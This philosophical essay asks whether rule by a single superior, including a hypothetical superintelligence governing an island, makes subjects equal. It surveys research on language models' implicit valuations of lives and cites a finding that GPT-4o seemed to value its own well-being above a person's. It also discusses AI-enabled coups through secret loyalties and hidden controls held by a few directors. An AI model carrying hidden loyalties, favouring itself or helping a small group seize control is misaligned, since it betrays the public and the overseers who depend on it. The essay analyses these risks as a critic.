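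Members of a foraging band usually begin with gentle ways of keeping one of their number from dominating the rest. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that when a !Kung hunter in the Kalahari killed a large animal, the others complained that it was skin and bones and hardly worth carrying home. They told Lee they did this to keep a successful young man from thinking of himself as a chief. Someone who goes on giving orders may find that people ignore him, or that the band moves camp without him. If he is violent and nothing else works, the others may kill him, sometimes by persuading his own relatives to do it.

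Hobbes argued that people are naturally equal partly because even the weakest can kill the strongest. The foragers Boehm describes rely on this ability to stop anyone from becoming a sovereign, a use Hobbes did not expect.

A defender of the levelling claim might reply that the band is a common superior, since every member has to submit to it. But the claim requires that no subject shares in the superior's position, and everyone who joins in the mockery does. The best hunter is mocked today but may join in mocking someone else tomorrow. Montesquieu's republic is similar, because its citizens are equal as people who rule together.

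Boehm's evidence has gaps. He depended on other people's fieldwork, and a visitor who stays for a year may miss some of the ways one family gets its way over another. The equality he describes often holds mainly among adult men, who in some of these societies have authority over women. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza, put more weight on their circumstances. Every man has weapons, anyone can leave camp, and people can find food without asking permission, so it is easier to walk away from a bully than it would be if he owned the only field.

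Boehm's cases still show that people can treat one another as equals without a common superior. They also show that equals can restrain would-be rulers only while those rulers are vulnerable. Laughing at a boastful hunter works because he cares what the band thinks, and leaving him works because he needs their help with large game such as giraffe. Neither method would work on Hobbes's man of irresistible power.

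## Could rule by a superintelligence make human beings more equal to one another?

The foragers' methods would not work on a superintelligence that needed nobody's help and that nobody could harm. Suppose an island of a million people hands its courts and its public budget to such a system. It decides every lawsuit, sets every tax and pays every pension, and its machines carry out its decisions. Nobody can overrule it, change its instructions or switch it off. Marta owns most of the farmland in one valley, and Pavel rents a few acres from her. Whether the system makes them more equal depends on how it rules, and the four arguments for equality under a common superior require different things of it.

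### Government without officials

The derived rank argument requires the system, and no human being, to assign all offices. The island's ruler would have almost no offices to assign, because it could read every tax return and hear every case itself. It would not need the class of agents that grew up under kings and Communist parties.

Hobbes's subjects are equal in court, and a superintelligence could extend that equality to life outside court. If the system had cameras everywhere, a landlord who hit his tenant would have to expect a judgment, even if the tenant was too frightened to complain. The drawback is that the ruler would watch everyone all the time, much as Tocqueville feared.

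Marta's land is a harder case because she inherited it and does not hold it as an office. A defender of the argument could reply that her title depends on the court that enforces it, so the land now comes from the system too. That is true, but the system may confirm her title. She would then keep the land only as long as the ruler allows, but Pavel would still pay her rent. People in the valley may also admire Marta's family and laugh at her jokes, which a court order can do little to change.

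A superintelligence might do better than a king at keeping intermediaries from gaining power. The people who guard a king's door are powerful because he can see only a few visitors a day. A system that can hold a million conversations at once does not need anyone to decide who gets to speak to it, so everyone can put their case to it equally easily. But this assumes that everyone has the same access to the same system, which AI companies do not currently provide.

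According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company's new model Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more users through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same restriction. OpenAI had already begun to sort users of an earlier cybersecurity model into tiers. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that users who pass stricter identity checks get more powerful features, and that security researchers can apply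 for an invitation-only tier.

OpenAI has a good reason for the restriction, since a tool that helps a hospital find flaws in its systems would also help a criminal find them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. The privilege is more like the doctor's flashing light than the lord's crest, because people can accept it without thinking that the testers matter more than they do. Still, a hospital with access can repair its systems sooner than one without, and a private company decides which hospitals get access. OpenAI says it wants to widen access, and its customers are not its subjects, so this case is evidence about the sale of a tool in 2026, not about a ruler. But only a few people or organizations seem likely to have the strongest systems at first, even if the makers hope that everyone will benefit.

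### Einstein and the village idiot

The comparison argument already has a secular version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that people wrongly put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, and that the two are almost at the same point on a scale that covers all possible minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Both men were arguing that a machine as clever as the village idiot might soon overtake Einstein. They did not offer the comparison as an argument for human equality, though others could easily use it that way.

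Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers an even wider gap, in which superintelligent AI is to us as we are to ants. Few people could tell a clever ant from a stupid one, or would care to, but differences between ants still matter to how they fare against each other, since the stronger of two ants gets the crumb.

The secular version has the same weakness as the chess club example. Extending the scale does not bring the two men closer together. No one has measured how far apart they are on it, either. IQ scores rank people against one another and have no unit that could also measure a superintelligence. The best reason for placing them close together is that their brains are so alike, which was just as true in 1905. A superintelligence could at most remind people of this resemblance, as thinking about robots may have done in some of Jackson and colleagues'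 experiments.

A superintelligence, unlike God, could also compete with Einstein for work. If a machine does better physics for less money, nobody needs to pay extra for Einstein, and his worth in Hobbes's sense, which is his price, falls towards the village idiot's. A lawyer who earns ten times as much as a porter will lose most of that lead once the system gives free legal advice. Marta's rents are safer, because the system cannot add land to the valley as easily as it can give advice. Competition from machines would therefore reduce the advantages of talent much more than the advantages of ownership.

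Field studies so far give mixed evidence on whether AI help narrows the gap between workers. In "Generative AI at Work" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom got a tool that suggested replies. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 per cent on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained most, while the best worked slightly faster but slightly less well. The researchers think the tool passed the best agents' habits on to the others.

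Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Kenya, where they gave randomly chosen small-business owners an AI adviser on their phones. The adviser had no clear effect on average, but businesses that had been doing well did about 15 per cent better, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. Both groups of owners asked for advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

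The difference makes sense because a support agent answers one question after another, so copying a good colleague works well. A business owner has to decide which problem to tackle and which advice to ignore, and people who are already good at this get more from an adviser. A superintelligence might choose the problem too, which would remove that advantage. Both studies used models that are now several years old, and both measured how well people worked, not how they treated one another. A firm whose beginners can match its veterans may pay the veterans less or stop hiring beginners.

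Even if machines made all human talents worth equally little, people could go on competing, as chess players have. In 1997 a computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and today no human player has a serious chance against the best programs. Players still compete for titles and study the rating lists, and the public still admires the champion. The comparison argument implies that these differences between players should matter less once a far stronger player arrives. Players do worry about access to the programs, because anyone who can secretly consult one on a phone can beat a grandmaster, and organisers search players for phones to prevent this.

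In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them, such as the house with the best view in the valley. Even if the system built every islander a good house, only some of the houses could be at the top of the hill. If it equalised incomes, Marta and her friends might care even more about hilltop houses, old family names and invitations. The system could assign the houses by lot, but assigning invitations would require telling people whom to like.

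### Who owns the master?

Under the sole master argument, Pavel is protected from Marta only if the system owns them both, and it cannot own them as their maker because it did not make them. Human beings made the system, so anyone who thinks that makers own what they make must conclude that the company that built it owns it. The islanders would then be the slaves of a slave, as in Yohanan ben Zakkai's complaint about the man with the pierced ear, and the company's shareholders would be everyone's masters.

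A defender could drop the claim of ownership and say that the islanders agreed to obey only the system, as Hobbes's subjects agree to obey the sovereign. But the agreement binds only those who made it, and it allows the system to appoint Marta as its deputy.

At present, an order from a machine usually comes from a person. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) discusses algorithmic intermediaries, the computer systems through which people now deal with one another. He argues that a person's relationship with a bot has so far been reducible to a relationship with whoever designs or deploys it. One of his examples is the software that monitors workers in Amazon's warehouses. If it told a worker to speed up, he would be obeying his employer, and he and the company's managers would not be fellow subjects of the software. Lazar allows that newer AI systems may be different. The ruler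 of the island is different, since by definition nobody can steer it.

The system could stop Marta from ruling Pavel without owning either of them. Suppose Pavel's family needs 100 crowns a month and can earn it only by farming Marta's land, so he will put up with a lot from her. If the system pays him 120 crowns a month out of the public budget, he can leave whenever he likes, just as Rav's labourer could leave at noon, and Marta will have to offer him terms he is willing to accept. She may remain much richer than he is. The payment works because it is enough to live on and does not depend on her. If tenants needed a letter from their landlord to claim it, she would be an intermediary, and Pavel would depend on her again.

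Someone like Filmer might still come to the valley and claim that the ruler has put him in charge. Pavel could check this by asking the system directly instead of interpreting a text. This would protect him against impostors as long as he could be sure the answer came from the system, but it would not help if the system confirmed the appointment.

### A judge without relatives

A superintelligence would have some advantages over a human being as an impartial judge. It would have no relatives to favor and no interest in the parties' money, and it would not get tired. But it would also lack the motives that Hobbes relied on to keep a sovereign fair, so its fairness would have to come from how people built and trained it.

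Language models, the AI systems that write text, give some idea of what training now produces. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for hidden preferences in 23 of them, and also calculated how models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o trade off the lives of people from different countries. Their method had three steps:

1. They gave a model two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in two countries, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They put the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.
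2. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers. The probability of picking *x* over *y* is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ turns the gap into a number between 0 and 1. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84 per cent of the time.
3. For each country they fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries comes from finding the numbers of lives that have equal utility.

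For example, suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and his colleagues reported roughly this rate for GPT-4o. They also found that it valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium, gives the order for eleven nationalities, with Nigerians first and Americans last. GPT-4o also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, so it might be biased if it had to rule on its own budget.

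Later research casts doubt on these figures. The exact rates are fragile because they grow exponentially with the gap in utility. Halving the gap in the example would turn a rate of ten to one into about three to one. The form of the question also makes a large difference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries on a four-point scale and on a five-point scale. On the four-point scale, it had to favour one country, and its answers produced a ranking. The five-point scale had a "No preference" option in the middle, and GPT-4o chose it for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 24 models. When asked about their preferences and allowed to answer neutrally, the models did so between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time.

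This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4o places a low value on American lives. It is less reassuring about a ruler, because a ruler often has no neutral answer available. If two villages need an ambulance and the island has only one free, the system must choose between them, and it might not do so by tossing a coin.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices to five models as a bare question and as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video script. The models' broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Lives in different parts of the world were among the outcomes whose ranking changed most. This makes it less likely that the models have a fixed bias against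 any nation, but a court that behaved this way would still be unfair, because two islanders with identical claims could get different awards if one wrote a formal letter and the other told a story.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences affect what models do. They had seven models write essays, translations and other texts for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high, such as saving lives of a favoured nationality, and others low. Other models judged the texts and preferred those written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When the writing models were simply urged to try hard, the judges preferred their texts 76.8 per cent of the time.

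The models therefore did not seem to work harder for the people they had ranked higher. But running a budget mostly means choosing between outcomes, so it is more like answering Mazeika's questions than entering an essay competition. A model that writes equally well for every region might still send most of the money to one of them.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people and 19 configurations of language models had to give a kidney to one of two patients or leave the choice to chance. Patient A, unlike Patient B, had never engaged in harmful behaviour. Models that reason before answering chose Patient A 9.4 per cent of the time, and the other models did so 24.7 per cent of the time, both far less often than people did. The models distinguished between the patients' levels of responsibility but rated it unfair to allocate a kidney on that basis. Giving no advantage for good behaviour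 is one kind of impartiality, but many of the people in the study evidently did not want it.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that all 11 models it tested put justice first among four principles of medical ethics. When they chose justice, it most often meant distributing resources equally, and less often distributing them according to need. The choice between these rules can determine whether patients live. Suppose the island has 100,000 crowns for 1,000 patients. Treatment costs 50 crowns each for 990 of them and 5,000 each for the other ten, who have a rare disease. Equal shares give every patient 100 crowns, which is twice what the 990 need and useless to the other ten. Distribution by need treats everyone for 99,500 crowns. Both rules are impartial, so impartiality alone cannot settle which one the system should use. The choice would depend on its training and would then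 apply in every hospital on the island.

Human judges are biased too, but in different directions, and a litigant can appeal from one to another. The islanders have nobody else to appeal to, and they may not even know that they need to. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, warns that people might be unable to tell whether a far more capable ruler is treating them as equals, even if it is. Conitzer imagines human beings who serve ants and take great satisfaction in killing anteaters. They end up breeding anteaters on huge farms so that they can kill more of them, and the ants cannot grasp what a farm is. Unlike the ants, the islanders could detect a crude bias by counting how often landlords win against tenants, but they probably couldn't detect one that a superintelligence was trying to hide.

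### Ten people with the controls

Now suppose that the company that built the system secretly kept a way to change its instructions, and that ten of its directors can use it. These ten are the island's real rulers, although nothing looks different at first. Pavel's 120 crowns arrive as usual, and the court treats him and Marta alike. Then one of the ten decides he wants a country house in the valley. On his instructions, the system finds pretexts to void Marta's title and end Pavel's lease, and both have to leave. Marta and Pavel are now about as equal to each other as they have ever been, but neither is equal to the director who took their land.

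The islanders' equality with one another will not last either. If each controller does favours for a hundred friends, and each friend passes on favours to ten more people, 11,000 islanders, about 1 per cent, have some connection to a controller. Marta, unlike Pavel, knows people who dine with a controller, so she may get her farm back.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, analyse how a small group could gain this kind of control over a real country. They worry that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, that somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system, and that a few officials could have sole access to a system's most dangerous abilities. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. *AI-enabled coups* also points out that even dictators today rely on other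 people to stay in power. A king's soldiers may refuse to fire, and his clerks may fail to carry out his orders. The ten controllers need neither soldiers nor clerks. The lack of human officials, which kept a new ruling class from forming when nobody controlled the system, now leaves nobody in a position to disobey.

A small lead could also grow into control without any plot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how this could happen if AI makes economic growth speed up. If two groups' wealth follows the same path, with one group a year ahead, and wealth doubles every year, the leading group is always twice as rich. But if wealth doubles in one year, quadruples in the next and grows eightfold in the year after that, the leading group will be twice as rich, then four times, then eight times, even though the other group does the same things a year later. A lead in access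 to AI that looks harmless in a slow economy could therefore put one group far above another in a fast one.

These arguments concern what might happen, and nobody can test them on an actual superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that concentrated power does not by itself prove that people will lose power permanently, and that anyone who argues that they will must explain why the usual corrections would fail. On the island, they fail because anyone with a complaint against the ten has to bring it to a court that the ten control.

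Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits to find secret loyalties, and sharing the most advanced systems among several parties. An audit might reveal the directors' hidden controls, but the islanders would then have to decide what to do with those controls, and no option produces equality under a common superior without some loss.

They could destroy the controls, which would prevent anyone from ruling through the system but also from repairing it. If it undervalued lives in Pavel's valley, it would go on doing so for as long as it ruled. They could instead give the controls to a larger group, such as a thousand people chosen by lot. A single member would find it harder to seize land, but the thousand would still have power over the other 999,000. As a related remedy, Mazeika and his colleagues suggest rewriting a model's preferences to match those of a citizens'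 assembly. They simulated the assembly using United States census data and did the rewriting themselves.

The islanders could also share the controls equally, so that any adult could propose a change to the system and a majority could make it. Marta and Pavel would have one vote each. But the system would no longer be the islanders' superior, since a majority could overrule it. It would be more like a very able civil servant, and the islanders would be equal as people who rule together, like the citizens of Montesquieu's republic.

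## Does equality among the ruled answer the objection to having a ruler?

The subjects of a totalitarian dictator can have exactly equal political power because none of them has any. Ronald Dworkin made this point in 1987, in the fourth part of his series "What Is Equality?", and summarised it three years later in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*. That paper compares the political power of private citizens horizontally, with one another, and vertically, with officials. The dictator's subjects are horizontally equal. A one-party state may also take great care to give every citizen exactly one vote for the party.

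The claim that subjection to a common superior makes people equal is only about how subjects compare with one another, but a subject who objects to a dictator is comparing herself with him.

Dworkin rejects equal power as an ideal. No country could give every voter as much power over national affairs as a junior member of Congress without giving up representative government. He also considers a weaker aim, equal influence. If a senator always voted as most of her constituents wished, her own opinion would affect her vote no more than any of theirs. Dworkin thinks this would be a mistake, because on a question such as capital punishment we want officials to lead, not just follow. His objection to dictators must therefore be different. He thinks the citizens of a democracy act together as a community and share responsibility for what it does, which a dictator's subjects cannot do.

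### Being set beneath someone

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects to rulers because of the rank they hold over other people. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that everyone has a claim against inferiority, which is a claim not to be set beneath another individual human being in a social hierarchy. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, explains that Kolodny treats this claim as basic, meaning that it does not depend on a claim to be better off or to be left unharmed. A slave whose master feeds him well and never hits him still has a claim against inferiority.

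Not every difference in power sets one person beneath another. A swimming teacher can give her pupils orders, but only about swimming, for an hour, and if they stay in the class. Kolodny calls such limits tempering factors, because they make a difference in power less objectionable or not objectionable at all. A state's power has few of these limits, since it lasts, covers most of life, and is seldom possible to escape. Kolodny also points out that the state consists of other people, so its subjects may be beneath those people.

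He therefore looks for other conditions that could stop officials from being superiors. Their power should have an impersonal justification, such as the public's need for order, and they should have no more discretion than that justification requires. They should use their power only for such impersonal reasons, obey the laws they make, and answer to the people they govern. Finally, everyone subject to their power should have as much opportunity as anyone else to influence how they use it.

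### A coin and a dictator

The last condition, which Kolodny calls Equal Influence, amounts to the rule that if anyone has a say, everyone must have an equal say. It sets no minimum for how much say people must have. Suppose a village of a hundred people has to dig its only well at the north end or the south end, and by custom the villagers settle such questions by tossing a coin. They all have the same influence over the result, which is zero, so the condition holds. If a benevolent dictator picks the site, he has all the influence and the other ninety-nine have none, so the condition fails.

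The dictator cares about the villagers, so he may well choose a better site for the well than a coin toss would. Kolodny's objection is that he sets himself above them, even if he decides well. If a coin toss leaves a woman with a long walk to the well, she has been unlucky, but nobody has set himself above her.

The coin has to settle the question itself, not who gets to settle it. If the villagers draw lots to choose a dictator, they have an equal chance of power but not equal power, like Tocqueville's villagers. *Representative Democracy and Social Equality* (Ingham 2021) quotes Elizabeth Anderson's example of a fair lottery for plantation overseer, in which the losers have to work in gangs under the winner's arbitrary orders. Somebody also has to decide which sites the coin chooses between. If a village elder can leave out the site beside her own house, she has influence that the others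 lack, even if the toss is fair.

Kolodny can agree that tossing coins would be a terrible way to govern, because people also have claims to things like clean water. Coin tossing might also fail a standard that Bengtson describes in *Having Enough of a Say*. Political Equality requires that everyone have an equal say, while Political Sufficiency requires that everyone have enough of a say, however much of a say others have. The villagers who toss a coin have an equal say but surely not enough of one. Under Political Sufficiency, the dictator's ninety-nine subjects have a complaint even if we leave him out of the comparison.

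Electing the dictator would not help much. Ingham imagines a slave-owner whose will lets his slave choose the next owner from a list. The slave is no more the equal of the new owner than he was of the old one. Sharp raises the same problem for Kolodny with an elected absolute monarch, and suggests on Kolodny's behalf that the people's influence has to continue after the election and that they have to remain above the officials they elect. For example, a village treasurer may control the money from day to day, but if the villagers meet regularly and can overrule her in a vote where each has an equal say, she is not their superior.

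The condition also depends on what counts as equal influence. Most philosophers who write about political equality say it means an equal opportunity to influence decisions, whether or not people use it. In *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, Wodak came to doubt this because of how Australia treated First Nations citizens between 1962 and 1983. They could register to vote in federal elections, but registration was optional for them and compulsory for everyone else. It is hard to say that they had less opportunity to vote, but if fewer of them registered, they had less influence as a group.

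Equal opportunity for influence differs from equal influence when a king listens to his subjects. Suppose he lets all of them send him petitions, and 90 out of 100 merchants do so but only 30 out of 100 labourers. If he gives every petition the same weight, the merchants have three times as much influence as the labourers, though all had the same opportunity. Their influence would be more equal if he ignored every petition.

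Neither view of political equality supports dictatorship. Wodak (2023), in *Political Equality of What?*, cites a remark by the philosopher Harry Brighouse about a "beneficent dictatorship" that gives everyone equal material goods. Such a dictatorship would still lack political equality, because its people would have little or no political influence.

### Equally powerless and still unequal

Subjects who are equally powerless against their ruler may still be unequal to one another. Suppose that a valley has a custom, which nobody there can change, of letting eldest sons use the mill before anyone else. Eldest sons have no more power over the custom than their sisters do, but it still gives them a privilege that their sisters lack.

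Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, discusses this kind of inequality in a reply to Sofia Alexandratos, who had argued that his tempering factors neglect the material and symbolic frameworks in which people deal with one another. Kolodny answers that if some people have more influence over these frameworks than others, the natural remedy is to give everyone equal influence. But if everyone is equally powerless over the frameworks, and the frameworks still give some people more power, authority or unmerited regard, the remedy is to change the frameworks themselves.

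The same is true if a king made the rule, so a king who wants to make his subjects equals has to do more than silence them all to the same degree.

To make his subjects equals, a king also has to do more than stop them from giving one another orders. Kolodny describes a society in which drivers often pick up white hitchhikers but never Black ones. The white hitchhikers have no power over the Black hitchhikers, but only the white hitchhikers can get to town. He also imagines a law that punishes assaults on white people more harshly than assaults on Black people. Both groups are equally safe because the two penalties deter attackers equally well, but the law shows more regard for white people. A king could have subjects who never command one another and still leave both inequalities in place.

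### Equality by permission

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton and a leading defender of republicanism, objects to a master's power even if the master is kind. Republicanism takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome, where a free person was someone with no master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), a draft for a September 2026 seminar, responds to Kolodny's 2023 book. Pettit says that one agent dominates another if it can interfere at will in that person's important choices, such as where to live or what to say in public. An employer who can fire people for their political opinions dominates his staff even if he lets them say whatever they like at election time.

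Pettit argues that good intentions satisfy Kolodny's theory too easily. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit imagines that Torvald is entirely well disposed towards her and regrets having this power. He reads Kolodny as holding that one person is inferior to another only if the stronger person uses or welcomes his power, or the weaker one submits to it. Nora would then not be Torvald's inferior, but Pettit argues that Torvald would still dominate her, since he could change his mind.

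Pettit adds that, on this reading, Nora could also end her inferiority by defying her husband, and might even be to blame if she did not. This result is strange if we apply it to a king, because he can still hang a peasant who feels no deference towards him, however admirable that peasant may be.

A king cannot imitate Torvald, however, because he has to use his power to govern. To avoid being a superior, he has to meet Kolodny's conditions for officials. Pettit observes that Kolodny does not make clear whether the law must force officials to meet these conditions or whether it is enough that they choose to. Kolodny also leaves open whether Equal Influence is always necessary. If choosing is enough and Equal Influence is not necessary, a conscientious dictator might come close to having no inferiors. He could obey his own laws and think only of the public good. It would be harder for him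 to be answerable to his subjects, because he could ignore their complaints whenever he liked.

Ingham's theory excludes this dictator more firmly. Arbitrary power, in his sense, is power to decide matters according to one's own preferences. He argues that a person who has more of it than others has a higher status than they do, however he uses it. Elected representatives have more power than other citizens but, if the institutions around them work, no more arbitrary power. The conscientious dictator could do as he pleased, so his subjects would have a lower status than him even if he always chose to be fair.

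Pettit also explains why treating all subjects alike is not enough. He distinguishes between a state's power to keep people in its territory, its power to discriminate between them, and its discretion over which laws to impose on everyone. A constitution could require a king to make the same laws for all his subjects while leaving the content to him. He could not ban one farmer from keeping goats, but he could ban everyone from keeping them. The farmer would be safe from persecution by name but would still depend on the king's will for his living. (If nobody else kept goats, even the first protection would be worth very little.)

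Pettit tests whether people are secure enough by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear the other's power to interfere, or to defer because of it. Two subjects of a levelling king might pass this test with each other, but neither would pass it with the king.

A defender of the king might reply that equal subjects can protect themselves by their numbers. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot depends on his people's taxes and obedience, so they could bring him down by refusing both. Pettit thinks this is a mistake. Every taxpayer may be willing to stop paying if the others do, but anyone who stops alone will go to prison. To act together, people need a plan and good reason to expect that others will follow it. Elections, courts and the right to protest provide such plans in a democracy. The foragers Boehm described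 could make plans face to face, which is much harder for a million people under a king who reads their letters.

If the people can control the government, they might seem to be a new master over each of their members. Kolodny raises this objection against Pettit. Pettit answers with the example of drivers, who together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road but have no plan for attacking cyclists together. Similarly, he says, a people can have a plan for voting out a government without having one for persecuting a particular citizen. This is a fair answer if the constitution limits what the voters can do, but it is less reassuring if a majority can vote for any law, including one against the citizen's religion.

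### Caste and friendship

The strength of the objection to having a ruler depends partly on why we value equality between people. Viehoff contrasts a society without castes, in which nobody counts as a higher or lower sort of person, with a friendship between equals. Egalitarians often use both examples without distinguishing them.

Friends need equal power over what they do together. If one of them always chooses where they go on holiday because she pays for it, or because she thinks she has better taste, something is wrong with the friendship, even if the holidays are good. Viehoff thinks that opposition to caste, unlike friendship, requires only that we can justify unequal power to people as moral equals, which is possible for the doctor's flashing light but not for the lord's crest.

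If the subjects of a single ruler have no ranks among them, the objection to caste applies only to the ruler. If he rules because he has royal blood, he forms a caste by himself. But if he rules because he settles disputes better than anyone else, and everyone benefits, his subjects might accept his power without accepting that he matters more than they do. They would still have to ask whether he needs all of that power, and whether he needs it for life.

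Friendship supports a stronger objection. The subjects may be friends with one another, but none of them can be the ruler's friend in the full sense while he decides everything. No justification for his power changes this, just as the rich friend's generosity doesn't give her a right to choose every holiday. But most citizens of a large country are strangers, and Viehoff doubts that they owe one another the kind of relationship friends have. The example of friendship, which clearly requires equal power, may therefore not apply to politics.

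Ingham thinks the objection to caste is too weak if it allows any inequality of power that we can justify to moral equals. It might then allow a system in which only people who pass a test may vote, since supporters can say that better voters would serve everyone's interests equally. Ingham takes it as obvious that this system would make those who fail the test socially inferior. Viehoff could accept the consequence, because he aims to show that equality of power is harder to defend than egalitarians suppose. *Social Equality and Democratic Authority* likewise argues that neither an approach that starts from valuable relationships nor one that starts from the badness of unequal power succeeds on its own.

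### Counting superiors

Suppose five farmhands, Anna, Boris, Clara, David and Emil, are strictly ranked. Anna may command the other four, Boris may command the three below him, and so on down to Emil, who commands nobody. A newcomer then takes over the farm, abolishes the ranking and puts himself above all five.

| | Superiors in the ladder | Superiors under the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 1 |
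| Boris | 1 | 1 |
| Clara | 2 | 1 |
| David | 3 | 1 |
| Emil | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |

Each superior counted in the table represents one unequal pair, such as Anna and Emil, so the number of unequal pairs falls from ten to five. Emil benefits most, because he now has one superior instead of four. Boris exchanges one superior for another. Anna is worse off, because nobody could command her before.

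In general, a strict ladder of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 unequal pairs, and a group of *n* equals under one ruler has *n*. Replacing the ladder with a ruler reduces the number from 4,950 to 100 for a hundred people, leaves it at three for three people, and raises it from one to two for two people. The result also depends on how unequal people were before the ruler arrived. If the five farmhands were already equals, the newcomer would raise the number from zero to five.

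The count leaves out the size of the gaps. Suppose each farmhand in the ladder owes every superior one day's work a month. Emil owes four days, Anna owes none, and the total is ten days. If the newcomer may demand two days from each of them, the total is still ten, but they share the burden equally. If he may demand ten days from each, the total rises to fifty. Emil then has one superior instead of four but owes two and a half times as much work as before.

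It also leaves out the possibility that the newcomer, who had the power to abolish the ladder, will restore it beneath himself. The farm would then have fifteen unequal pairs, the original ten plus his five. If the probability that he does this is *p*, the expected number of unequal pairs is 5 + 10*p*, which is worse than the original ten when *p* is more than one half.

Pettit would say that this calculation leaves out part of the objection. He distinguishes between the possibility that somebody will gain power over you and the fact that somebody has it now. Five equals without a ruler run some risk that one of them will seize control. The newcomer already has control, and their equality depends on his permission even if *p* is close to zero. A promise to keep them equal would reassure them more if they could hold him to it.

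### Outweighing an objection

Emil now has fewer superiors than before, but that does not answer Anna's complaint. Kolodny holds that any objection to a social structure must be one that some individual has on his or her own behalf. Anna had no right to command the others, so she cannot complain about losing that power, but she can complain that the newcomer now commands her.

Emil can complain as well, although the change has helped him. If a man drives four thieves out of your house and then takes your television, he has helped you, but he still owes you a television. Emil has good reason to prefer the newcomer to the ladder, but he can still ask why he should have any superior at all.

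Sharp asks why being subject to someone's power and receiving less regard than others should count as the same kind of complaint. If they are different, the trade is even harder to assess, because a gain in one relationship cannot simply cancel a loss in another. Suppose Emil's neighbours used to sneer at him but left him alone, and now they treat him with respect while the newcomer decides whom he may marry. He has gained regard and lost control over his life, and the table cannot show whether this is an improvement.

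The newcomer has a better case if the five could not stay equal without him. Perhaps Anna would rebuild the ladder as soon as he left, as Hobbes would expect. He could then justify his position as a service to all of them, and an opponent of caste might accept it. He would have to show that he has no more power than the service requires. Foragers stop people who try to dominate them, so he would also have to show that the others could not stop Anna themselves.

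Even if he shows this, some objection may remain. Viehoff distinguishes between treating equality as a baseline and treating it as an ideal in its own right. On the baseline view, power should be equal unless there is a good reason for inequality, and such a reason removes the objection completely, just as you have nothing to regret once a friend releases you from a promise. On the ideal view, a good reason can outweigh the value of equality but does not remove it, just as someone may be right to miss a wedding for a funeral and still regret missing the wedding. Horizontal gains can then be large enough to make a ruler the best choice available, but his subjects are still right to regret having one.

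### Levelling by conquest

Colonial rule tests this conclusion, because colonial governments sometimes defended conquest by pointing to the people it had freed. France annexed Madagascar in August 1896 and abolished slavery there the following month, freeing perhaps half a million people. In 1897 it exiled the queen and abolished the monarchy. These changes removed the ranks of slave, master and queen among the Malagasy, but the new government forced the inhabitants to work on roads and other public projects. Over the following years it also introduced a separate legal code under which officials could punish them without a trial.

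The political theorist Lea Ypi argues in "What's Wrong with Colonialism" (2013) that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. This wrong does not depend on taking territory that belongs to somebody else. A colonial government could therefore treat all its subjects alike, and even treat them well, and still wrong them, because they have no equal part in setting the terms of its rule.

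A defender of the French could reply that the queen had not offered her slaves equal terms either. That is true, and Ypi's principle condemns slavery for the same reason it condemns colonial rule. The principle does not imply that a freed slave was wrong to be glad, but under it, one ruler's failure to offer equal terms gives another no right to withhold them.

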